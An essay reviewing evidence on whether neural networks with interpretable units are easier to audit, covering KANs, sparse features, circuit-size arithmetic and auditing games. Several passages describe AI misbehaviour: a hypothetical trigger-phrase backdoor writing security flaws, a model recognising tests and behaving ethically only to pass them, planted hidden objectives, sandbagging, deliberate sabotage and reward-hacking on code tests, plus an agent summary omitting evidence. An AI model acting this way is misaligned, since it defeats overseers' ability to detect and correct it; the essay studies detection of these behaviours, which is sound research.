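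Pruning can make a KAN harder to interpret. For the relativistic addition of velocities, (*u* + *v*)/(1 + *uv*), the researchers designed a five-layer KAN by hand, but training and pruning produced one with only two layers. Two layers are enough because velocities add once they are converted to a quantity physicists call rapidity. A physicist might recognise the trick, but most other people would see three unfamiliar curves. The researchers concede that compressing information into a smaller network than people are comfortable with can make interpretation "subtle".

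### One layer and two in particle physics

In those examples, the researchers already knew the answer. In *KAN We Improve on HEP Classification Tasks?*, Erdmann, Mausolf and Späh (2025) tested KANs on a task with no known formula. The networks had to distinguish simulated particle collisions that produce a Higgs boson with a single top quark (the signal) from those that produce one with a top quark and its antiparticle (the background). Each collision came with 22 measurements.

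The simplest KAN had one layer, with one curve per measurement. It added the 22 results and converted the sum into a probability. Statistics predicts what these curves should look like. If the measurements were independent and the two kinds of collision equally common, then

log-odds of signal = Σᵢ log [ *p*(*x*ᵢ | signal) / *p*(*x*ᵢ | background) ]

The ideal curve for each measurement is therefore its own log-likelihood ratio. The learned curves that Erdmann and colleagues examined resembled these ratios, with some differences that they attribute to correlations between measurements. This is strong support for the interpretation, because the researchers computed the expected curves directly from the data. Using the sizes of the curves to judge which measurements mattered also gave results similar to those of two standard methods.

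When Erdmann and colleagues added a second layer with three hidden nodes, each measurement had three curves, which clearly differed from both the log-likelihood ratios and the one-layer curves. The size of a curve was also no longer a direct measure of importance. A network with 45 hidden nodes had 1,035 curves, and they consider it difficult for people to interpret.

The readable one-layer KAN was 81.5% accurate, about 1.5 percentage points below the larger KANs. The difference looks bigger in a measure physicists often use, the share of background collisions a network lets through when it is set to keep 70% of the signal. The one-layer KAN let through one in 11.4, a third more than the 45-node KAN, which let through one in 15.2. The best MLP performed about as well as the 45-node KAN.

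A one-layer KAN is also an additive model, a type that statisticians used long before KANs. It is legible, but that is not evidence that the deeper networks, which are what is new about KANs, are legible too. *CVKAN* (2025), which extends the design to complex numbers, acknowledges that deeper networks are harder to understand from their parts.

### Where the design helps

The critical review *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Hou, Ji and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2025) concludes that KANs outperform MLPs only on data generated by formulas. Its main comparison comes from *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024), which tested the two designs with equal numbers of parameters or arithmetic operations.

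| Task | MLP | KAN |
|---|---|---|
| General machine learning, accuracy | 86.16% | 85.96% |
| Computer vision, accuracy | 85.88% | 77.88% |
| Language, accuracy | 80.45% | 79.95% |
| Audio, accuracy | 17.74% | 15.49% |
| Formulas, error (lower is better) | 0.0074 | 0.0012 |

Yu and colleagues also found that an MLP with splines as its activation functions matched or beat the KAN at fitting formulas. The KAN's advantage there seems to come from the splines, not from putting them on the connections. This doesn't affect the argument for legibility, because only the KAN keeps each input's contribution separate.

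A network can fit data from a formula with low error without anyone having recovered the formula. Liu and colleagues report that KANs came second to last on GEOBENCH, a benchmark for methods that search for formulas. They explain that KANs are at a disadvantage there because they can fit functions that have no simple formula, and argue that the benchmark's scores don't reflect the benefit of letting a person interact with the network.

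Other comparisons favor KANs more. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), KANs were more accurate than MLPs on 9 of 12 structured datasets. But the result can depend on the choice of MLP. In *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026), a physics study, the KAN's advantage shrank from 0.0009 to less than 0.0001 when a tuned MLP with a different activation function replaced one with default settings. Training time is a more consistent drawback, and Hou and colleagues cite slowdowns of 1.36 to 100 times.

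The review counts medical imaging as a partial exception to the poor results in vision. Its main example is U-KAN, which marks out structures in medical images. The review lists interpretability as the advantage because doctors value mathematical transparency. That is a reason doctors might want readable curves, but it isn't evidence that they can read U-KAN's. The curves in an image network probably take learned mixtures of pixels as inputs, rather than named measurements like those in the one-layer physics network.

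Hou and colleagues call the interpretability of KANs "largely illusory" for language tasks because, they argue, the curves rarely correspond to meaningful linguistic operations. They cite no experiment for this claim.

Supporters of KANs don't have that evidence either. No published study appears to have asked people to rate the curves or to use them to find a network's errors. *KANs need curvature* (2026) argues that smoother curves make KANs easier to interpret and may be worth a small loss of accuracy. This is plausible, but it is again an argument about how the curves look. *A Survey on Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (2024) considers KANs less interpretable than decision trees and linear regression, and recommends supplementing them with tools such as SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction and also works on MLPs. The claim that KANs are legible therefore rests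 on researchers' own demonstrations, the best known of which involve an imaginary user.

### Nearly 900,000 curves in a small language model

Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, replaced the MLPs in a six-layer transformer of about 10 million parameters with KAN layers. Each KAN layer has a curve for every connection between its 384 inputs and 384 outputs, so the model has 884,736 curves. The MLPs in their standard model have 9,216 neurons. At ten seconds per curve, a person would need nearly 2,500 hours to look at all the curves.

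Alves and Vicente used automatic measures instead. They checked whether any of six simple functions, such as a cubic or a sigmoid, fitted each of the 50 most active curves in each layer almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.99).

| Grid intervals | Error on new text | Curves that fit a simple function |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 13.3% |

The curves were simple mainly because a coarse grid allows little else. In an untrained network with the coarsest grid, about 63% of the most active curves passed, so training accounts for only about a third of the 97% pass rate. The test also covered only 300 curves, or 0.03% of the total. Most of the fits were cubics, and an auditor can't learn what a curve does with language from knowing that it is a cubic.

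The curves did have a practical use in pruning. Removing the least active 20% to 25% of them increased the error by less than 0.005. However, Alves and Vicente could remove a similar share of an ordinary MLP's neurons with little loss.

They also compared designs on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences, where chance is 50%. Two KAN variants scored about 63%, as did the ordinary MLPs, but these variants keep ordinary weight matrices and share a few learned functions among groups of nodes. The version with a separate curve on every connection, which is the one people are meant to read, scored about 59%.

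At larger scales, the evidence comes from single training runs. A 125-million-parameter variant with a tiny network on each connection had a perplexity of 20.96, compared with 16.58 for an MLP model of about the same size (lower is better). A 286-million-parameter variant with shared functions also did worse than an MLP model after the same amount of training. Alves and Vicente examined the curves only in their small models, which have roughly 10 to 14 million parameters. Qwen3-32B, the model in Cammarata's audit, is more than 2,000 times as large.

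## Why readable units may not make a readable behaviour

Raters judge only a sample of units, because nobody can rate 884,736 curves by eye and large language models have millions of neurons. Even a perfect score on the sample would not establish that the rated units produce the behaviour an auditor cares about (premise 3), or that understanding units is enough to understand a behaviour (premise 4).

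### A harmful behaviour in the unreadable 5%

Imagine a network with 10,000 neurons, of which 9,500 are readable. Its one harmful behaviour is to put a security flaw into the code it writes when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Twenty of the 500 unreadable neurons produce this behaviour.

Raters who judge 60 random neurons, as in the SoLU study, will find about 57 of them readable. They have only an 11% chance of seeing any of the 20 harmful neurons, and one they did see would look like any other unreadable neuron. Rating all 10,000 neurons wouldn't help, because the ratings wouldn't distinguish the 20 from the other 480 unreadable ones.

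In a second network, only 60% of the neurons are readable, but 20 of the readable ones produce the same behaviour. An auditor looking for the security flaw would be better off with this network, although its pass rate is 35 points lower.

A pass rate gives every unit the same weight. The obvious remedy is to weight or sample units by their effect on the behaviour:

weighted pass rate = Σᵢ *e*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σᵢ *e*ᵢ

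Here *r*ᵢ is 1 if unit *i* is readable and 0 if not, and *e*ᵢ is how much ablating the unit changes the behaviour. For the security flaw, the first network scores 0% and the second 100%.

The example is extreme. If readability were unrelated to the behaviour, the chance of all 20 neurons falling in the unreadable 5% would be less than 1 in 10²⁶. But a rare behaviour might end up there because raters usually see examples from ordinary text, which may never contain the trigger phrase, so the neurons' top examples could look like noise. In a SoLU network, the behaviour could also depend on features that LayerNorm hides from raters.

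The available evidence suggests the opposite, at least for common behaviours. Marks and colleagues found that dictionary features with a large effect on a task got higher ratings than random ones. Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, similarly reports that random neurons and connections in weight-sparse transformers are generally much less interpretable than those in the circuits his team isolated. But these researchers chose simple behaviours to study, so their results may not apply to a rare one that nobody chose.

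The behaviour may also run through parts that nobody rated, such as attention heads, which Sharkey and colleagues note can be polysemantic too.

A more basic limitation of sampling by effect is that the auditor needs examples of the behaviour first. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes Neel Nanda's earlier suggestion that researchers might be able to detect deception by looking at random parts of a model, since this is a much lower bar than a full audit, but objects that it is hard to see how reverse engineering a random circuit would help. The alternative, called enumerative safety, is to list every type of feature in the model. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël calls this procedure very poorly specified and says that similar attempts on vision models didn't quite work.

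Measured effects can also be wrong. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to produce the security flaw. Ablating one changes nothing, because the other takes over, so both get an effect of zero and nobody rates either. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) lists it among its reasons for doubting that anyone will fully reverse engineer a large model soon. Ablating neurons in pairs would catch this case, but 10,000 neurons make about 50 million pairs to test.

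### When every unit has to be right

Now suppose that an auditor has found the right units. If the auditor reads each unit correctly with probability *p*, the readings are independent, and the behaviour needs *k* units, then

probability that all readings are correct = *p*ᵏ

The table uses the approximate pass rates of standard and SoLU neurons, and Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B. These figures give a sense of scale, but none is the probability of a correct reading, since raters can pass a neuron they have misunderstood.

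| Chance of reading one unit correctly | All 4 units correct | All 12 units correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.5% | 0.0003% |
| 0.60 | 13% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 66% | 28% |

Raising the share of readable units from 35% to 60% makes a four-unit circuit almost nine times as likely to be read correctly, but the auditor still fails 87% of the time. With 12 units, failure is nearly certain at either percentage.

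Shortening the circuit can help more than making its units more readable. Starting from 12 units at *p* = 0.35, raising *p* to 0.60 multiplies the chance of success by about 640, while cutting the circuit to four units multiplies it by about 4,400. Two circuits are equally hard when

*k*₂ / *k*₁ = ln *p*₁ / ln *p*₂

For 0.35 and 0.60, the ratio is 2.06, so under this model SoLU's gain in the smaller networks has about the same effect as halving the length of every circuit. The circuits in weight-sparse transformers were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models. That figure counts edges, however, and unfaithful pruning may account for part of the difference.

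When *p* is close to 1, the result depends almost entirely on the expected number of mistakes, *k*(1 − *p*). Halving the error rate then helps as much as halving the number of units in the circuit. Even at 90% accuracy, an auditor who reads a 100-unit circuit should expect ten mistakes.

Circuits vary widely in size. Gao compares his team's circuits with a well-known one from 2022, which a small language model uses to choose the right name at the end of a sentence. That circuit has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and leaves out the MLPs. According to Gao, weight-sparse models can do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is awkward, because his team trained new models instead of explaining an existing one.

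The formula clearly underestimates what people can do with more time. The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes, so at *p* = 0.60 Gao and colleagues would have had about one chance in 460 of reading them all correctly. Yet a day's work produced an explanation that held up in their tests.

### Clustered mistakes, tests and partial explanations

Mistakes are probably not independent. Suppose an auditor reads 95% of units correctly in half of all circuits, perhaps because those circuits concern grammar, and only 25% in the other half. The average is 60%, but the chance of reading a whole four-unit circuit correctly is 41%, compared with 13% if mistakes were independent. For a 12-unit circuit, the chance is 27% instead of 0.2%.

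Mistakes can also be spread so that they affect every circuit. If every four-unit circuit contains three units that the auditor reads correctly 80% of the time and one that nobody can read, the average is again 60%, but the auditor never understands a whole circuit. The auditor can't distinguish between these cases from a random sample of units, because the sample doesn't record which units work together.

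Auditors can also test their readings and try again. Suppose that a test exposes 80% of wrong readings and never rejects a correct one, and that each new attempt has the same chance *p* of success. The chance *p*′ of ending with a correct reading satisfies

*p*′ = *p* + 0.8(1 − *p*)*p*′, so *p*′ = *p* / (0.2 + 0.8*p*)

This raises the auditor's chance of getting a single unit right from 0.35 to 0.73 in the less readable network and from 0.60 to 0.88 in the more readable one. The auditor now gets all four units right 28% of the time in the less readable network and 61% in the more readable one. The advantage falls from ninefold to about twofold, so better tests reduce how much an architecture gains from units that are easy to read at first glance.

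Ablation alone may not be a good test. Ablating the neuron that fires on both chess and Korean makes the network worse at chess, as expected from the label "chess", and the label's error stays hidden unless the test includes Korean pages. Gao favours a stricter test, similar to the one Tigges and colleagues ran with simulated activations, and for circuits he favours causal scrubbing. He says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures researchers can think of, so they have to use weaker ones for now.

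The last assumption to relax is that the auditor must understand every unit. The next table shows the results if understanding three-quarters of them is enough.

| Units in the circuit | Correct readings needed | *p* = 0.35 | *p* = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 13% | 48% |
| 12 | 9 | 0.6% | 23% |

Starting again from 12 units at *p* = 0.35, raising *p* now gives a success rate of 23%, while shortening the circuit gives 13%. So which kind of legibility matters more depends on how complete the explanation has to be.

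An incomplete explanation is sometimes enough to predict a model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues' account of the bracket-counting circuit covered less than a fifth of its edges, but correctly predicted a mistake in the full model. In the security-flaw example, however, the one neuron an auditor does not understand could be the neuron that detects the trigger phrase, so the auditor would know how the network writes the flaw but not when.

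Even correct readings of every unit may not explain the behaviour. The KAN that multiplies two numbers, for example, still required some algebra after its curves were identified. A larger network could require much longer derivations, and *p*ᵏ doesn't account for possible errors in them.

Cammarata is more optimistic about how readings combine. In passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata compares interpretability to a crossword, in which each answer constrains the ones around it. If the comparison holds, *p* rises as the auditor fills in more of the network, and understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most. He also expects a concept like "deception" to consist of smaller parts that nobody would think to look for in advance, which is another reason to map everything first.

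This answers the independence assumption well, but it is a prediction about a nearly complete map, which nobody has for a large model. Crossword solvers also know how the answers have to fit together, whereas wrong labels on two neurons can support each other. Nanda is unconvinced for a different reason. According to Hindustan Times, he accepts that researchers can make sense of some of what a neuron does but doubts that they can guarantee a complete picture. IBTimes UK reports that he called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

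### Millions of labels without a summary

Elhage and colleagues write in the SoLU paper that even if people could reliably interpret every MLP neuron, they would still be far from fully understanding the best models. GPT-3 has millions of neurons. Large teams of contractors could in principle label them all, but nobody could make general statements about the model without some way to structure or summarise the labels. Elhage and colleagues call this the problem of "scaling or integration" and consider it one of the major open problems in the field.

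Suppose a model has 5 million neurons, each with a ten-word label. The labels would total 50 million words, or about 500 long books, and they wouldn't describe the connections between neurons. An auditor could search them for "security flaw", but would find nothing if no single neuron represents one.

Some neurons may form families that can share a description. Elhage and colleagues noticed that many early neurons in their SoLU models respond to a particular token in a particular language, such as "die" in German. One description with blanks for the token and the language would cover the whole family. If the family covered 1,000 tokens in each of 20 languages, that description could replace 20,000 labels. In vision models, they say, similar regularities can simplify circuits by as much as 50 times. But a 50-fold reduction would still leave 100,000 descriptions for 5 million neurons, and most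 neurons may not belong to families.

Larger models may also have more specialised neurons. Elhage and colleagues saw cases where one neuron in a small model seemed to split into several in a larger one. A neuron that detected hexadecimal text, for example, seemed to become several neurons that each detected a specific character. Narrower neurons are easier to label, but explaining the model's behaviour means combining more of them. An architecture could therefore get better unit ratings while its behaviour becomes harder to summarise.

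Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, also treats scalability as a separate challenge. He says his group had focused on superposition because the field's other hopes depend on solving it. Readable units may well be necessary for a readable network, but choosing an architecture by its ratings is justified only if readable units are also close to sufficient.

### Language models as readers

AI agents can now write the labels instead of people, as they did for Tigges and colleagues. If language models can also read and summarise millions of labels, it may not matter whether people find the units legible.

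*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) takes this idea further and proposes training AI assistants to interpret other models. An assistant would learn from a task that requires knowledge of a network's internals, such as predicting the effect of an intervention or finding the neurons whose ablation turns off a behaviour. In one such system, the Predictive Concept Decoder, an encoder compresses the network's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder has to answer questions about the network from that list alone.

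In this scheme, sparse features are useful because people can inspect them, whether or not they solve superposition. People still need something legible, but it can be the list of concepts passed between the two parts instead of the network's own neurons. A developer could leave the architecture alone and train the assistant to produce explanations that help people, which the post suggests rewarding directly.

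It is hard to know whether the assistant is right. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that a model used to turn activations into words can invent the thoughts it is supposed to report, and nobody can trace which part of the activations led to its explanation. One remedy in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* is to have assistants make claims that people can test. If an assistant claims that 20 neurons cause the security flaw, an auditor can ablate them and try new prompts without reading the other 9,980.

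Legibility to people therefore still matters for checking an AI assistant's explanations, even if it matters less for finding them. A circuit with a few clear units is easier to check than a long one. However, a developer can learn little about either finding or checking explanations from a pass rate for random neurons. It would be more useful to know how accurately AI assistants explain behaviours in each architecture, and how often people catch the assistants' mistakes.

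### Full understanding or usefulness on tasks

How much of a network must be readable also depends on the goal. In December 2025, researchers at two leading companies published opposing views on whether the field should try to understand networks fully or to be useful on particular tasks.

Gao, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, argues for full understanding. He compares studying a model from the outside to debugging a program by making it print a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals little, and the overall picture may be misleading. A real debugger lets the programmer see at once that many assumptions were wrong. Gao expects full understanding to help in the same way when outward behaviour can't separate two hypotheses, for instance when a model may be scheming (behaving well only to hide other goals).

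His second argument is that future systems will probably differ a lot from today's, and developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. A commenter on his post adds that using an interpretability tool to correct models creates pressure toward models whose problems the tool can't detect, and that a deeper understanding would let developers fix the cause of a problem instead of the signal.

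Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had given up full reverse engineering as their main goal over the previous year. Their leading example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had unexpectedly shown no misaligned behaviour in existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction in its activations that represented awareness of being tested, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, and the researchers understood very little of what else was happening in the model.

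This is a strong example because the audit produced an important result without depending on readable units. But the auditors already suspected what was wrong. In the security-flaw example, nobody would know which contrasting prompts to write.

Nanda and colleagues also cite their own disappointment with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 improving them, judging progress by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but later concluded that they couldn't say how useful a lower reconstruction error was. They learned more from trying the autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a model's representation of which people and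 places it can recall facts about.

The failed prediction is direct evidence against assuming that readable units are useful, although it concerns dictionary features rather than architectures. The success with discovery is the better argument for readable units, because an auditor needs discovery when the behaviour is unknown.

Judging by tasks has its own risks. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, yet miss strategic deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more broadly that interpretability has overhead that simpler methods don't, so the research that survives is whatever outscores those methods, even if it explains nothing.

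Another commenter on Gao's post argues that full understanding is impossible because no person could hold in mind all the detail that an AI system has absorbed from the world. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid this problem, because the person would also have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model, such as in the unreadable 5%, invalidates the answer. The commenter still wants such research to continue, since it may produce new tools and is more likely to apply to very different future systems. Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

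The two views imply different standards for a legible architecture. Gao would value a small, fully understood model even if its design could never scale, because people who understood a GPT-1 would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Nanda and colleagues see no sign that inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough for frontier use, and would judge research on them by its results on tasks. By that standard, a new architecture has to beat the simplest methods that work on an ordinary network, which in the Sonnet 4.5 audit used one direction and two prompts.

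## What experiments with human auditors show

Premise 5 is that auditors work faster and are right more often when the network they audit has readable units. No published study appears to have varied the architecture, had its units rated, and then measured how quickly and accurately people analysed whole behaviours.

Several studies provide partial evidence. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* varies the architecture, but its evidence is mostly circuit size, apart from a correct prediction about bracket counting. For *ICA Lens* (2026), experts labelled 50 random components in each of three language models. The components are directions found by independent component analysis, a statistical method that needs no trained dictionary. The experts were highly confident about 127 of the 150 labels, but confidence can be high when accuracy is low, as it was for DINOv2. *Simplifying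 Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) tests an interface for such analyses, but its user study collected only subjective ratings after short sessions.

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) has the closest design. It compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version whose final layer has few connections. From each version, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of classes that relied on the same feature. Crowdworkers looked at the three images from each class that activated the feature most, then decided whether the images shared a pattern and whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. This is a step towards finding a network's faults, since relying on a pattern in the surroundings may be one. But the two versions differed only in the last layer. The workers also judged one shared feature at a time, so their answers can't show how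 often someone would correctly explain a whole behaviour in a given time.

### Removing a gender cue by hand

The best evidence that people can use readable units comes from Marks and colleagues, who trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly in these biographies, so the classifier could succeed by learning either one. They then tested it on equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

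To repair the classifier, the researchers found the 67 sparse-autoencoder features that contributed most to its decisions and inspected each by hand. They judged 55 irrelevant to the task, including some that promote words associated with women. They ablated those 55, then retrained the classifier on the original biased data. In the table, "worst group" is the classifier's accuracy on the one of the four gender and profession combinations that it handled worst.

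| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 single coordinates removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

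The judgements were clearly informative. They worked at least as well as an automatic choice that had access to gender labels, and retraining brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data. Marks and colleagues also tried the procedure with single coordinates instead of features, but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

This is also a rare case in which people rated the units and other people used units of the same kind to change a behaviour. The ratings were high for this task, at 81.5 out of 100, and the edit worked. But the case involves only one network, so it can't show whether a network with better ratings would have been easier to repair.

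It is even weaker evidence about speed. The people judging the features were the researchers, who had built the gender bias into the data and knew what to look for. Nobody timed them, and no comparison group tried to diagnose the classifier from its predictions alone. Such a group might have noticed the bias within minutes, because the original classifier misclassifies most of the worst group. But they still would not have known which parts of the network to remove, so the features probably helped more with the repair than they would have with the diagnosis.

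### People hunting for planted behaviour

An auditing game tests diagnosis more directly. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another tries to find out what it is. The best-known game with human auditors is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model's hidden objective was to please the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. Four teams with different kinds of access investigated the model, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

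The teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the teams' success to inspecting the active features. The game also produced techniques that need no access to the network's internals. In one, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can bring out knowledge it has learned to hide as an assistant.

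Readable features can therefore help people find a model's hidden objective, which unit ratings alone don't show. How much the features helped is unknown, because the teams chose their own methods and no team had the same access without the features. Three successes in four attempts also give a wide 95% interval for the success rate, from 19% to 99%.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that a human team with a fixed number of hours correctly classified only one of five models at first, and two of five after getting more methods.

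By contrast, one researcher correctly classified all five models in a game that Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues ran at Anthropic (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). Three of the models had learned to sabotage the company's work and two were benign. An AI agent tested the models in about 2,100 conversations, and the researcher then had two hours to study the results. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Coin tosses would classify all five correctly one time in 32.

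The researcher used only the models' behaviour. The saboteurs did not try to hide, so the audit was easier than one for a concealed objective, but it shows how much an auditor can do without reading any units. An architecture has to improve on that to satisfy premise 5.

The person was also essential, because the agent's own reports pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but left it out when it summarised thousands of them. An auditor with labels for millions of neurons would face the same difficulty, and could miss the right label even if it was in the collection.

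### When a visible model makes mistakes harder to see

None of these games had a control group. Older experiments on much simpler models did, and their results suggest that people who understand a model may still miss its errors.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Participants in the same experiment all saw the same apartments and nearly always the same predictions. Some saw the model's formula and others only its output, and the model used either two properties of the apartment or eight.

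People who saw the two-property formula were significantly better at guessing what the model would predict, so that model was more legible in the terms used for neural networks. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-property model did, although following the predictions would have improved their estimates.

The experiments tested error detection with an apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom and did not account for the unusual combination, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. People who saw the formula had the information they needed to spot the problem, yet in the first experiment they corrected the price less than people who didn't see it.

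| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Did seeing the formula make people correct the error less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the apartment. The last two experiments support this, because the harm vanished when people had already thought about each apartment or had a reason to look at it closely. But the formula did not make people significantly better at correcting the error in any experiment, even when they had the warning.

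The participants were members of the public who spent a short time with a linear formula, so the results may not carry over to experts who audit neural networks for hours. But in the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-property formula were worse at guessing the model's predictions than every other group, including people who saw no formula. This is worrying because a large network with readable neurons also shows its reader a great deal of detail.

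### Finding a vision model's biases

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations of a neural network against a plain alternative. The network classified pictures of two imaginary animals that differ in leg position. The researchers arranged the training pictures so that the network learned to rely on the animal's colour and, to a lesser extent, the shape of its blocks. Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

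Each participant saw one of three displays:

- a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how confidently the network assigned them to each animal
- counterfactuals, which show how a picture would have to change for the network to change its answer
- concepts, which are directions in the network's activations, illustrated by example pictures with the relevant regions highlighted

Concepts are the closest of the three to the units discussed so far. The researchers found them with matrix factorisation, which is related to the method Colin and colleagues used for their dictionary features.

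| Display | All attributes (%) | Legs (%) | Colour (%) | Background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of pictures | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 95.8 |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 |

People who saw the concepts did far worse than people who saw only pictures and predictions, and worse than guessing. Most of them believed that the irrelevant background mattered, and in many of their written answers they complained that the highlighting was inconsistent or covered too much. Colin and colleagues' participants had predicted the responses of similar units more than 80% of the time. The networks and pictures were different, but the contrast suggests that people can do well on a test of single units but still be bad at finding out what the network relies on.

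The comparison put concepts at a disadvantage. Sixt and colleagues designed the pictures to challenge existing methods, and highlighting a region can't show whether its colour or its shape matters. The five concepts they displayed also correlated only weakly with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34), so premise 3 may have failed as well as premise 5. Counterfactuals did no better than the grid overall, but they were much better for finding the colour bias, which people with the grid found hardest to see.

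Two other studies asked people to find biases using explanations. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), a classifier was trained on images that showed every dog in front of a bamboo forest and every bird against the sky. Participants who saw maps of the pixels that influenced its decisions did not convincingly reject it, though they did reject models with other faults. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), 200 participants judged a classifier of dog breeds, either with one of three kinds of explanation or with none. The researchers told only half of them that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal. This difference matters for audits because an explanation that confirms a suspected bias may be of little use to someone who doesn't already suspect it.

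Both studies asked whether people would recommend the model for use, which is a poor measure of what they had noticed. In pilot tests, Sixt and colleagues found that people called a model fit to use even when they knew it was biased. They also cite earlier studies in which explanations did help people find biases, so the evidence is mixed and doesn't justify assuming a benefit without testing for one.

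### AI auditors and readable features

Most recent tests of auditing tools use AI agents as the auditors. Recruiting enough human experts for a statistically meaningful result is "near-impossible", according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), and a person who has learned the answer can't repeat the same audit, whereas researchers can rerun an agent as often as they like with no memory of earlier attempts.

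Anthropic had an AI agent play the hidden-objective game that three of four human teams had won. A single agent won 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents won 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data were key to winning. This is the most favourable result for readable units in any audit by AI, but it comes from one model with one planted objective, and the researchers had developed the agent on the same game.

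Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

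The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which generated varied openings for the model to continue as plain text rather than as chat, raised this to 58.0%. The next two best tools also worked through the model's inputs and outputs. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model.

Features made a large difference in some cases. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent found this in one of 16 attempts by chatting with it. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 when it used features related to AI governance and regulation to guide its questions. But two tools that only prompted the model succeeded in 15 of 16.

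An audit can fail even when the features are readable and relevant. In another case, a model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The autoencoder surfaced a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can surface accurate evidence without the auditor reaching the right conclusion. They also saw agents neglect good strategies to follow noisy leads, which resembles what happened to the people who saw the apartment formula.

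In all of these games, someone had planted the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that arose without anyone intending them. For example, Gemma-3-27B was shown a short function that returns random numbers from 2 to 11. When the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30.

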